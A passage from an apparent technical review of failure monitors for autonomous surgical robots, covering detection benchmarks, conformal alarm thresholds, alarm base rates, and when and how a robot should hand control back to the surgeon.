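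3. In training on successful demonstrations, it learns which images plausibly follow.
4. During a run, the monitor waits for the four movements to finish and calculates how poorly the actual image fits.

The score comes from a technique called flow matching. In training, the model learns a velocity F that gradually carries a random starting point to a plausible image, as a variable τ goes from 0 to 1. The monitor runs this backwards from the image that the camera actually delivered:

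dx/dτ = F(x, τ, c), from x(1) = z back to x(0)

r = ‖x(0)/σ‖²

Here z is the compressed image, c stands for the earlier images and commands, σ is the spread of the random starting points, and r is the score. An implausible image gets a high score because it leads back to a starting point far outside the usual range. In theory, a plausible image scores about 2,048 on average, because each of its numbers contributes 1. The monitor raises an alarm when r exceeds a threshold set from earlier successful runs.

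Engineers can get other scores from a world model, such as the error between the predicted image and the real one, or the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, using recordings of a technician remotely steering a two-armed robot to plug in cables in a data centre. The uncertainty score caught 95.1% of the failures and the prediction error caught 87.5%. The test set had only nine failed runs and seven successful ones, and both scores gave false alarms in about 12% of the successful runs.

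Ward and colleagues think that uncertainty did better because a prediction can match the real image by luck. Huang and colleagues object that uncertainty measures confidence in the forecast, not whether the forecast came true. The objection seems right in principle, since a model can predict with low uncertainty that the needle will follow the gripper and still be wrong.

FoMo-FD's eight-step memory window covers less than a second on the real robot. If the run is already abnormal when the window begins, the next image may follow normally from the previous ones, and FoMo-FD may miss the failure. It would probably also miss a clean cut through the wrong duct, because the tissue parts as expected when the scissors close. Huang and colleagues note that longer tasks such as suturing may need a longer memory or information about the current phase of the task.

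### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or video. To use one as a monitor, engineers describe the task and its possible failures, show the model recent video, and ask whether the task is going wrong. The model needs no training on surgical errors. In principle, it could also detect that the robot has skipped a check, which a monitor with a one-second memory can't do.

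The results so far are poor. Low and colleagues tested whether five general models could identify which ten-second clips from robotic prostate operations contained errors. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of error clips and the share of error-free clips classified correctly, ranged from 47% to 51%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

Low and colleagues did better with a system that checks each clip for problems of timing, position and procedure, using instructions based on surgical checklists, and then takes a weighted vote. It reached 59% on one set of videos and 56% on the other, while a classifier trained on labelled errors reached 62% and 60%. The checklists evidently helped, but all these figures are too low for a monitor that has to decide when to interrupt an operation.

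Römer and colleagues add that these models are slow and raise an alarm only once an error is visible. If the error is a wrong cut, the alarm comes too late to prevent it.

### The FoMo-FD comparison

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how these methods compare. They tested FoMo-FD and adapted versions of the other methods on the same recorded runs, but left out classifiers trained on labelled errors.

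The robot performed four tasks. In simulation, it picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On a real dVRK, it pulled synthetic tissue aside and inserted a shunt. Each policy learned from one operator's demonstrations, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each real one. There were 20 failure modes, such as dropping the needle, grasping it insecurely, or moving differently from the command. The researchers collected 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones. The policies produced 90 of the failures unaided, and the researchers induced the other 230. The wrist-camera monitor detected the induced failures more often than the unaided ones. A detection counted only if an alarm came at or after the start of the failure.

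One camera was at the robot's wrist, close to the instrument tip, and another had a fixed view of the workspace. The table gives the overall rates and three of the most instructive failure modes. The two scores based on the policy's proposals aren't specific to either camera.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Blood over the view, needle pickup | Needle slipping in the gripper | Frozen camera |
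|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| FoMo-FD without commands, wrist camera | 83.4% | 3.8% | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| FoMo-FD, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Image score (logpZO), wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Image score (random network distillation), wrist camera | 42.2% | 2.5% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
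| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Entropy of one policy's proposals | 29.4% | 0% | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Vision-language model, fixed camera | 20.3% | 12.5% | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

Measuring disagreement between copies of the policy didn't catch the problem in any of the 20 needle-pickup runs in which blood covered the view. The researchers had simulated the blood by drawing droplets on the images and blurring them, so every copy received the same spoiled picture, and their disagreement evidently didn't grow enough to trigger an alarm. This is worrying for surgeons because blood often gets on the camera during surgery and is an obvious reason for a robot to stop.

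Disagreement did much better at detecting problems with the robot's grip on the needle, catching 19 of 20 drops and 17 of 20 insecure grasps. The better image score showed nearly the opposite pattern, catching all 20 blood-covered views but only 12 of the drops and 5 of the insecure grasps, presumably because an empty gripper or a poorly held needle changes the image much less than blood does.

The frozen camera shows why a world model needs the robot's commands. An unchanging picture is normal when the robot is standing still and suspicious only if the robot has just commanded a movement. FoMo-FD caught nine of ten wrist-camera freezes with the commands and two without them. None of the methods from other groups caught more than one. For most other failures the commands mattered less, and the version without them still detected 83.4%.

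The vision-language model raised alarms only slightly more often in failed runs than in successful ones. With the wrist camera, it gave a false alarm in 13 of the 20 successful ring-over-post runs. Its one clear success was detecting a displaced shunt, which is easy to see and to describe in words. With the fixed camera, it detected the displacement in all ten runs and gave no false alarms in that task, while FoMo-FD detected it in five. The model received only one image per second, so it could easily have missed a brief slip. It also had only eight billion parameters, and a larger model might do better.

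### The time to an alarm

Huang and colleagues measured delay by replaying the recordings at their original speed and timing the gap between the start of a failure and the alarm, including computation time. For the 306 failures that FoMo-FD detected with the wrist camera, the delay averaged 0.98 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.71 seconds. Since a delay can't be negative here, a spread that large means that many alarms came quickly and some came very late.

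The delay before the alarm depended heavily on the type of failure. The alarm took an average of 0.07 seconds when the robot lost its grip on the tissue, 1.70 seconds when the camera froze, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. The delay varied most when the robot's grasp of the ring was insecure, with a mean of 1.94 seconds and a standard deviation of 4.83. The simulator ran at about a fifth of real speed, so the delays in the two simulated tasks don't translate directly to an operation.

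These averages also leave out the 14 failures that FoMo-FD missed, for which the delay has no limit. The surgeon's reaction time adds to the delay.

### What the comparison leaves open

Huang and colleagues designed FoMo-FD and also adapted all the methods they compared it with. Using the same recordings for every method makes the comparison fairer than one between separate studies, but several of the adapted methods differ from the originals in ways that could have made them perform worse.

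The disagreement score detected a much smaller share of failures after it was adapted to a different policy and longer tasks. Thompson and colleagues used five copies of a policy that received the tissue's outline, and checked how disagreement changed after the first movement. The adapted version used three copies of a policy that received camera images, on tasks with many more steps. In the original study, the position score detected 90% of failures, with false alarms in 21% of successful runs. The adapted score detected 32.2%, with false alarms in 2.5%. Its stricter threshold explains only part of the gap. With thresholds chosen afterwards to allow every method a 5% false alarm rate in each task, it still detected only 34.4% of failures.

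The difference is bigger for world-model uncertainty, which caught 95.1% of failures in Ward and colleagues' own test and 4.1% in the adapted version with the wrist camera. Ward and colleagues' model outputs its uncertainty directly, while Huang and colleagues took 16 samples from their own model and measured how much they differed, which is a different quantity. The low figure is therefore evidence against measuring uncertainty that way in FoMo-FD's world model, but it is weak evidence about Ward and colleagues' monitor.

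Römer and colleagues' monitor combines a check for unusual images with a check on the entropy of the proposals, but the two were tested only separately. Combining them wouldn't have improved detection at these thresholds, because an alarm that requires both signs can't catch more failures than the weaker check, which caught 29.4%. The combination might still have done better with looser thresholds, since requiring both signs is meant to prevent the false alarms that looser thresholds cause.

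Even so, FoMo-FD's lead with the wrist camera is probably too large for adaptation alone to explain. With 5% false alarms allowed, it caught 96.9% of failures, against 73.1% for the better image score. The headline result was slightly lucky, since when the researchers trained the model four times from different random starting points, it caught 93.4% of failures on average, with false alarms in 4.7% of successful runs.

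Independent evidence for this type of monitor comes mostly from outside surgery. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes another monitor based on learned prediction, which detected 15 of 18 failures when a real robot packed reels and 11 of 12 when a simulated one sorted a toolbox. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in 80 trials. The monitor ran live, and when it raised an alarm, the robot attempted a recovery that engineers had defined in advance. The real robot recovered from 13 of its 18 failures. Huang and colleagues have so far tested FoMo-FD only on recordings.

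### The effect of the camera

FoMo-FD's detection rate fell from 95.6% with the wrist camera to 46.2% with the fixed camera. Most of the lost detections involved small events at the instrument tip. It caught 18 of 20 insecure needle grasps and all 20 insecure ring grasps with the wrist camera, but none with the fixed one. It still caught all 40 tissue retraction failures with the fixed camera, probably because a sheet of tissue is large enough to follow from a distance.

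This is a serious limitation for surgery because the camera on a da Vinci sits on its own arm, not at the instrument's wrist. A laparoscope can move much closer to the instruments than the fixed camera in this experiment did, so a monitor using one might perform somewhere between the two results, but nobody has shown this. Blood, smoke and the instruments can also block the only view.

FoMo-FD is also no longer the best method without the wrist camera. With 5% false alarms allowed, it caught 48.8% of failures using the fixed camera, slightly fewer than the better image score (52.8%) or the entropy of the policy's proposals (54.1%). Huang and colleagues found that longer windows would have improved the fixed-camera result, which suggests their main settings suited the wrist camera better.

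Combining methods helps when they miss different failures. Adding the fixed camera to the wrist camera raised detection by less than one percentage point, because FoMo-FD already caught nearly every failure with the wrist camera that it caught with the fixed one. Pairing FoMo-FD with the image score logpZO, and counting an alarm from either, raised detection with the fixed camera from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

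## When low confidence should lead to a handover

A monitor's score is of little use until someone sets a threshold above which the robot raises an alarm. If the threshold is too low, the robot will keep interrupting the surgeon, and if it is too high, failures will go undetected. Even with a good threshold, an alarm only means that something may be wrong. Whether the surgeon should take control depends on how well the surgeon would do compared with the robot, and on the harm the switch itself could cause.

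### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past successful runs, so that the false alarm rate has a known bound. Huang and colleagues calibrated their world-model monitor, FoMo-FD, in this way:

1. Choose a, the highest acceptable false alarm rate, such as 0.05.
2. Let the robot perform the task until it has N successful runs, and record the monitor's score throughout each one.
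3. Keep only the highest score from each run, its peak.
4. Sort the N peaks from lowest to highest.
5. Take the peak ranked k as the threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

With N = 19 and a = 0.05, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds this threshold.

This works because, if a new successful run is like the 19 old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It ranks highest, and so causes a false alarm, one time in 20, or 5%. In general, the chance of a false alarm is (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) if no two peaks are equal, and the choice of k keeps this at or below a.

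With N successful runs, the bound can't go below 1/(N + 1), because the method never sets a threshold above the largest recorded peak. A 1% bound therefore requires at least 99 successful runs.

Since the threshold comes from each run's peak, the bound covers the whole run. This avoids the build-up of false alarms from judging each short window separately, but false alarms can still add up across the tasks in an operation. If each of SRT-H's 17 gallbladder tasks had its own threshold with a 5% false alarm rate, and the false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a faultless operation would be 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%. Engineers could keep the total below 5% by setting a to 0.05/17 for each task, but they would then need 339 successful runs of every task.

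They could instead treat the whole operation as one run, which would need only 19 successful operations, but one threshold would then have to suit both the easiest and the most difficult step. Huang and colleagues tried letting the threshold vary during a run. With the wrist camera, this cut FoMo-FD's false alarm rate from 2.5% to zero, but also cut its detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%. For the entropy of the policy's proposals, false alarms rose from zero to 17.5% and detection fell from 29.4% to 10%.

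The threshold also depends on whose runs engineers use to set it. Huang and colleagues found that the median peak was 2.2% to 8.4% lower in the robot's own successful runs than in the operator's demonstrations. A threshold based on demonstrations would probably have been a little too high and missed some failures.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch, so even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it. The guaranteed false alarm rate is also an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have collected, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher. With 19 independent runs, the true rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 peaks fall within the lowest 90% of normal peaks, which has a probability of 0.9^19, or about 14%.

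### Why a new patient may break the guarantee

The calculation assumes that a new successful run is as likely as any of the old ones to have the highest peak, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. This is reasonable when the same robot repeats the same task on the same artificial tissue, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but much less so when the robot moves to a new patient.

Suppose the 19 peaks range from 2,100 to 2,600, so the threshold is 2,600 (these figures are invented). The next patient has inflamed tissue, which raises every score by 20% without making the task any harder for the robot. A run that would normally have peaked at 2,300 reaches 2,760 and triggers an alarm. In this patient, false alarms could be common whatever bound the engineers chose. If a patient's tissue instead produces unusually low scores, the threshold is too high, and the monitor may miss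 a failure it would have caught in another patient.

More runs don't help much if they come from the same few patients. A hospital with 100 successful runs on five patients would nominally have enough for a 1% bound, but it would know little about a sixth patient. Counting each patient once would be safer, and would require 19 patients for a 5% bound and 99 for a 1% bound. The patients would also have to be typical, but surgeons trying out a new robot are likely to start with straightforward cases.

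Engineers can recalibrate on a test bench whenever conditions change, but they can't do this with a new patient, because the robot can't clip the same artery 19 times before the operation.

### How many alarms are real

A surgeon who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong. This depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the monitor. In the wrist-camera comparison, FoMo-FD had a detection rate of 95.6% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If the robot failed in one run out of 100, then 10,000 runs would include 100 failures, and the monitor would catch about 96 of them. It would also raise false alarms in about 248 of the 9,900 successful runs. Only 96 of the 344 alarms, or 28%, would be real.

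The share changes greatly with the failure rate:

| Failures in 10,000 runs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,780 | 125 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 956 | 225 | 81% |
| 100 | 96 | 248 | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | 250 | 4% |

Robots tend to fail often in laboratory tests, as in the top rows of this table. Without deliberate interference, Huang and colleagues' robot failed in 10 of 20 attempts to pick up a needle, 5 of 20 to place a ring, 6 of 20 to insert a shunt and none of 20 to retract tissue. An alarm that is nearly always right on a robot like this would usually be wrong on one good enough to operate on patients, because that robot would fail much less often.

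If one run in 100 fails, catching every failure would raise the share of real alarms only from 28% to 29%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be just under 1%, and guaranteeing that rate would take slightly more than 100 successful calibration runs.

The 28% is also rough, because the false alarm rate is based on only two false alarms in 80 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.7% to 8.7%, so the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from 10% to 58%. Both false alarms came from the 20 runs of the ring task.

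The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If one run in 100 fails, a run without an alarm has only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being a failure, provided that the robot fails in ways the monitor can detect. This calculation does not cover a policy that cuts the wrong duct with high confidence.

### Comparing the robot with the surgeon

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if carrying on has a higher expected harm than handing over. To apply that criterion, it helps to split the harm of handing over into S, the expected harm if the surgeon does the same part of the operation, and C, the harm risked by the switch. If R is the expected harm of carrying on, the robot should hand over when

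R > S + C

Handing control to the surgeon causes delay and can harm the patient. An instrument may jerk or lose its grip as control passes, and a surgeon who has only been watching tends to perform worse at first.

Suppose an alarm sounds while the robot is clipping an artery, and 28% of such alarms are real. A failing run will do 100 units of harm if the robot carries on and 20 if the surgeon takes over. A run that is going well will do no harm in either case. The switch itself adds 3 units of expected harm. All these figures except the 28% are invented. The expected harm is then 28 units if the robot carries on (R) and 8.6 if the surgeon takes over (S + C, or 5.6 + 3), so handing over is much better even though nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false.

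If p is the chance that the alarm is real, the surgeon saves 80p units on average, so handing over is worthwhile when p is above 3/80, or 3.75%. If one run in 1,000 fails, 3.7% of alarms would be real, and it would be very slightly better for the robot to carry on.

If the robot is only picking up a loose thread, the surgeon might prevent at most 1 unit of harm by taking over, which is less than the 3 units that the switch risks. The robot should therefore not hand over, however high the monitor rates the probability that the grasp is failing.

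Using one threshold for the whole operation is a poor choice because conformal calibration limits how often the robot interrupts unnecessarily but does not account for what a missed failure would do to the patient. Engineers can correct for this by setting a separate limit on false alarms for each step. They might accept false alarms in 20% of successful runs when the robot clips an artery, but only 1% when it picks up thread. The 20% limit would also be easier to calibrate because it needs as few as four successful runs, although four runs would be very little evidence of what normal clipping looks like.

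No one can measure R, S and C directly during an operation. Records of similar steps can give rough values for R and S, but these estimates are least reliable for unusual patients, where the decision matters most. C depends on what the surgeon is doing at that moment, and it probably rises with every false alarm because surgeons become slower to respond. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding in advance which steps should trigger a handover than for calculating an answer during surgery.

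### Two tests of the comparison

The best-known attempts to compare the human and the robot come from the research group that developed STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) describes an experiment in which an operator and the robot cut a flat pattern in pig fat, using an instrument that cuts with electric heat. Blood covered part of the pattern.

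The researchers measured how accurately the operator and the robot each followed the pattern when working alone. They used these measurements to build a confidence model for each, then a function that allocated control based on both confidences. Maryland Today's *Tag-team Robot Surgery* reports that the robot was steadier and more accurate when cutting a circle or a straight line, but couldn't determine where to cut when there was a lot of blood. The surgeon could still rely on judgement and experience.

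Shared control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% compared with manual control and reduced the operator's working time to 44%, so most of the benefit was in the surgeon's time. The experiment is still valuable because it measures the surgeon's performance. A monitor that tracked only the robot would have requested help wherever blood hid the line. That would have been correct here because the surgeon could cope with the blood, but the same request would have achieved nothing if the surgeon had been unable to cope either.

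However, the confidence models came from measurements on the same kind of pattern. In a real operation, nobody will have measured how well this surgeon copes with this patient's bleeding. A flat piece of fat also doesn't bleed or move, so a clumsy handover could do little damage.

In 2021 the group tried a similar idea on stitches. STAR sewed artificial models of the vaginal cuff, the top of the vagina, which must be sewn shut after the uterus is removed. The robot placed a stitch without help when it was highly confident, and otherwise asked the operator whether to adjust the position. The researchers compared the results with closures by an experienced surgeon.

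STAR placed 85.4% of its stitches accurately when working alone and 98.1% when the operator intervened 25% of the time. The stitches were 1.6 times as consistent as the surgeon's in spacing and 1.8 times as consistent in the amount of tissue they held. These measures of neatness don't establish that the closure would have healed better or leaked less.

STAR correctly predicted whether its own stitch would succeed 94.74% of the time, whereas always predicting success would have been right about 85% of the time. Not all of its requests for help were necessary. The interventions raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, so if the 25% refers to stitches, about half the interventions made a difference. That makes asking worthwhile, because the robot can ask where a stitch should go before the needle enters the tissue, when waiting is usually safe.

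This was also only a partial handover, because the operator corrected the position and the robot could still sew. When the robot has trouble choosing a target but not moving the needle, a correction keeps the robot's steadiness and avoids most of the harm from switching control to the surgeon.

As Huang and colleagues point out, such methods depend on labelled outcomes from one particular task, so they have the same weakness as error classifiers when a stitch fails for a new reason. Kam, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure*, more directly prevent some failures. Their robot plans its stitches to minimise collisions between the suturing tool and the tissue, so it should need to ask for help less often.

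### Who should start the handover

A handover can start when the robot requests it or when the surgeon overrides the robot. Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to find a tennis ball in a maze and avoid a trap.

The robot learned by trial and error how valuable each action was in each of 480 states (combinations of position and direction). The researchers stopped its training early, so that on average only 91.8% of its chosen actions would lead to the ball within 30 moves. They then tested four measures of confidence in 200 versions of the maze. In each case, the robot would request a handover in the 15% of states where its confidence was lowest.

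The best measure checked whether the robot's estimate of an action's value had settled. It smoothed the last 20 estimates, found a value near the top of their range, and calculated how far this was from the current estimate. A small gap meant high confidence. This measure triggered a request for 82.7% of the bad actions and let 90.9% of the good ones go ahead. The next best measure compared the values of the two most promising actions. It caught 67.3% of the bad actions, but often triggered requests when two actions were equally good.

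Measuring confidence by how often the robot had visited each state in training worked worst. The robot had spent most of its time near the starting point, so its measured confidence was always high there and low further away, regardless of how good its actions were. A surgical robot could have the same problem if its training recordings contained many easy openings and few difficult endings.

Even with the best measure, only about 45% of the requests for help were justified. Just 8.2% of the actions were bad, so the good actions that triggered a request, 9.1% of all good actions, outnumbered the bad actions that did. Crockett and colleagues' F1 score of 94.4% doesn't reflect this problem because it counts letting a good action go ahead as a success, so a robot that never asked for help would have scored about 96%.

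Seven people then supervised the robot under two arrangements, for two minutes each, while playing a card-matching game on another screen. In one, they had to notice problems themselves and press a key to take control. In the other, the robot beeped and waited for them to choose its next action.

| Average result | Robot requested handovers | Person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls found | 24.00 | 19.29 |
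| Card matches made | 19.14 | 16.86 |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 47.61 | 60.47 |
| Rated usability (0 to 100) | 79.05 | 63.21 |

Crockett and colleagues report statistically significant differences in tennis balls and usability, but not in card matches or workload. In their significance tests, they seem to treat the 14 rounds as more independent than they were, since the same seven people played both versions. The most convincing result is that all seven said deciding for themselves took more mental effort, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

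The experiment supports having the robot request help when its supervisor has other work to do. People who kept checking the robot did worse at the card game, and people who concentrated on the cards left the robot stuck for longer. A surgeon supervising one operation has no such competing task, but their attention can still drift when the robot goes a long time without needing help.

The maze experiment doesn't support relying only on the robot to request help. The robot missed about 17% of its bad actions, and a person watching might have caught some of those. It could also wait indefinitely for an answer in the maze. Requests by the robot and monitoring by a person were alternatives in the experiment, but a surgical robot can and should offer both.

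### Blending the surgeon's commands with the robot's

Instead of handing over control, a system can combine simultaneous commands from the robot and the surgeon, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. Engineers call this blending. Maryland Today describes the STAR method as giving control to either the surgeon or the robot, but the patent application *Confidence-Based Robotically-Assisted Surgery System* (2021) describes manual and automatic commands that run in parallel and are combined using models of the surgeon's and the robot's errors.

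Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, give a clear formula for the combination, which they tested on a dVRK:

τ = λτᵣ + (1 − λ)τₕ

Here τ is the point the instrument moves towards, τᵣ is the robot's own target, and τₕ is the target the robot predicts from the surgeon's hand movement. The weight λ is the robot's confidence. At λ = 0 the instrument follows the surgeon, as in teleoperation, and at λ = 1 it follows only the robot's target, as in supervised autonomy. A handover is a jump from λ = 1 to λ = 0.

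Hu and colleagues calculate λ from whether the camera can see two markers, one on the instrument and one on the artificial tissue:

λ = α/(α + β)

Each time the camera sees at least one marker, α rises by a fixed amount. Each time it sees neither, β rises. Suppose α is 9 and β is 1, so λ is 0.9, and the surgeon's target is 10 mm to the right while the robot's is 4 mm to the right. The instrument heads for a point 4.6 mm to the right. If the camera then loses both markers for ten updates, and each one adds 1 to β, λ falls to 0.45 and the instrument heads for 7.3 mm. Control has moved towards the surgeon without an alarm or a sudden change. (The figures are invented.)

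Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. If the surgeon steers to the left of an artery and the robot steers to the right, equal weights send the instrument straight into it. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by setting λ separately for each direction. For example, while the surgeon pushes the needle through, the robot influences movement only along the wound, to avoid tearing the tissue, and the surgeon controls the other directions. If the surgeon's movements match none of the four stages of suturing that the robot recognises, λ is zero in every direction.

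People with different levels of skill finished sooner and were more satisfied with this system than with ordinary teleoperation. The test conditions may have favoured blending, because the researchers used a flat display instead of the usual three-dimensional view and added a 50-millisecond delay. Both make ordinary teleoperation harder, and the system compensates for delay by moving towards where it predicts the surgeon's hand will go.

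λ also measures something narrow. It shows whether the camera can see the markers, not whether the needle is in the right place. A robot that had a perfect view of the wrong duct would have high confidence and would pull the surgeon's instrument towards it.

Blending has one clear advantage over handover, because the surgeon is already moving the controls when trouble starts, but it doesn't free the surgeon to do anything else. It can also make responsibility harder to assign, since a bad cut may result from combining a surgeon's command and a robot's command that would each have been harmless alone. If a robot has to work by itself most of the time, a clear handover is probably safer than a gradual one, because the surgeon can always know who is moving the instruments.

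### Replanning sooner and moving more cautiously

The robot can handle some problems without a surgeon. If the tissue shifts while the robot is carrying out movements it planned from the last camera image, the remaining movements are out of date. The simplest remedy is to stop early and plan again.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, describe a way to decide when. Their policy turns random numbers into a plan, so they run it twice with nearly the same random numbers and compare the two plans step by step:

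δᵢ = ‖Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ − Aᵢ⁽²⁾‖

Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ and Aᵢ⁽²⁾ are the two plans' movements for step i. If a tiny change at the start makes the plans diverge, the later movements are probably unreliable. The robot follows the plan until δ exceeds a fixed limit or jumps sharply between steps, then plans again from a new image.

The researchers tested early replanning on a two-armed robot with instruments adapted from the dVRK. The robot completed 12 of 20 needle tasks, compared with 11 without early replanning. On artificial tissue, where it had to grasp, lift and cut out a marked spot, it completed 16 of 20, compared with 11. With so few runs, even the tissue improvement could be partly luck.

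A separate test suggests that replanning more often helps even without the new measure. In ten attempts at the cutting task with each method, the robot succeeded four times when it always carried out the longest permitted series of movements, six times with the best fixed length, and seven times with the adaptive method. The adaptive method shortened the series most during cutting, as it should have, averaging about 17 movements out of a possible 25, compared with 24 during lifting.

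A new plan helps when the old one is out of date, but not when the policy is wrong about the anatomy. If it has mistaken one duct for another, it will probably make the same mistake with a new image. Replanning can also hide problems from the surgeon. A robot that replans ten times in a few seconds is having difficulty, so it would be sensible to limit how many times it can replan before requesting a handover.

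The robot can also keep going but leave a wider margin for error. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, did this with a robot that moves the laparoscope. It has to keep the tip of the surgeon's instrument inside a circle in the camera picture. A statistical model, trained on earlier movements, predicts how far the camera's actual movement will differ from the commanded one, and how uncertain that prediction is. The robot then uses a smaller circle of radius

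r − βσ

where r is the normal radius, σ is the uncertainty and β sets how cautious the robot should be (it is unrelated to the β in Hu and colleagues' formula). With an invented radius of 300 pixels and β = 2, an uncertainty of 20 pixels shrinks the circle to 260 pixels, and an uncertainty of 60 shrinks it to 180.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a Toumai, a commercial surgical robot, during a practice lymph node removal. The instrument stayed in view more than 99.9% of the time. Under uncertainty, tracking errors were over 77% lower than with the comparison methods, and the camera moved much less.

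Caution works well here because there is a safe direction to move in, towards the centre of the picture. A robot dissecting between an artery and a bile duct may have no such direction, since moving away from one brings it closer to the other. The formula suggests requesting a handover when the uncertainty becomes so large that the circle shrinks to nothing, because no camera position then meets the safety requirement.

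### Choosing a response in surgical cases

The same low confidence score can require very different responses, depending on what the surgeon could add and how quickly harm would follow. The judgements in this table come from comparing R with S + C, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Situation | Reasonable response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue is an unusual colour but the robot is working normally | Carry on, with a wider margin | The switch risks more than the colour does |
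| A needle slips in the gripper before it enters the tissue | Grasp again, and request a handover if that fails | A retry is cheap and harms nothing |
| A smeared lens hides the duct | Stop and have the lens cleaned | The surgeon has the same bad view |
| The robot can't tell which of two ducts to clip | Ask the surgeon to choose | The robot needs a decision and can still place the clip |
| A clip closes partway and the artery bleeds | Request a handover immediately | Harm grows by the second, and replanning would waste time |

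A robot can try the milder responses first only if the surgeon would still have time to take over if they failed. Regrasping a needle takes a few seconds and has few other drawbacks. If an artery is bleeding, the same delay leaves the surgeon less time to understand the situation and act.

The table leaves out the policy that confidently mistakes one bile duct for another, because no confidence threshold would stop it. Requests for a handover should therefore depend on the step as well as the confidence score. Before cutting any duct, the robot could always ask the surgeon to confirm that the dissection has reached the critical view of safety. This would add only a brief pause to a gallbladder removal, at a point when the surgeon can still prevent the injury. The surgeon would have to examine the anatomy afresh, though, to avoid being misled by the same illusion.

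## How to warn the surgeon, and whether the surgeon is ready

A correct handover request fails if the surgeon doesn't notice it, misunderstands it or can no longer do the step well by hand. Researchers have measured very little of this in surgeons working with autonomous robots, so most of the evidence comes from studies of clinicians judging computer advice and drivers taking back control of automated cars.

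### Presence, situation awareness and readiness

It is easy to check whether the surgeon is present. The da Vinci console, for example, has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer. But a surgeon can look into the viewer without paying attention to the operation.

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on and where it is leading. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) divides it into the standard three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. If a clip has closed only partway across an artery, perception means seeing the blood, comprehension means realising that it comes from the clip, and projection means expecting the bleeding to get worse if the gripper lets go.

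A surgeon who is ready to take over is aware of the state of the operation, but also has both hands on the controls, knows what to do next and can do it well. A surgeon returning from a phone call may have the skill to take over but not know what is happening, and a trainee who has watched every second may still lack the skill.

Surgeons' situation awareness can suffer even in teleoperation, where they move the instruments themselves. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, surgeons tend to become immersed in the console and block out the rest of the room, which often leads to robotic arms colliding. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* reports a survey of 152 surgeons and trainees in which 32% thought robotic surgery had harmed their situation awareness compared with laparoscopic surgery. Those with more years of robotic experience were less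 likely to think so. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure awareness directly. A surgeon who only supervises an autonomous robot has less reason to keep track of the instruments than one who moves them.

Sensors might detect some lapses. In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021) review eye tracking, heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity as signs of a surgeon's workload and stress. They note that wearable sensors can be cumbersome and their data hard to interpret. These signals also do not show whether the surgeon has correctly identified the ducts.

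Asking the surgeon is more direct. In simulators, researchers measure awareness by freezing the task and questioning the person about what is happening. Before an irreversible step, a surgical robot could similarly pause and ask the surgeon to point out the structure it is about to cut.

### What a handover request must convey

A handover request has to answer four questions. The examples are invented, for the case of the half-closed clip.

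| What the surgeon needs to know | Example | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is control passing to me? | "Take control", then a sign that the hand controls are active | Waiting for the robot to act |
| What was the robot doing? | "Clipping artery, left gripper holding it" | Opening the gripper and releasing the artery |
| What is it unsure of? | "Second clip may be open" | Searching for the fault in the wrong place |
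| How long do I have? | "Bleeding, act now" | Inspecting the scene for too long, or rushing when there is no need |

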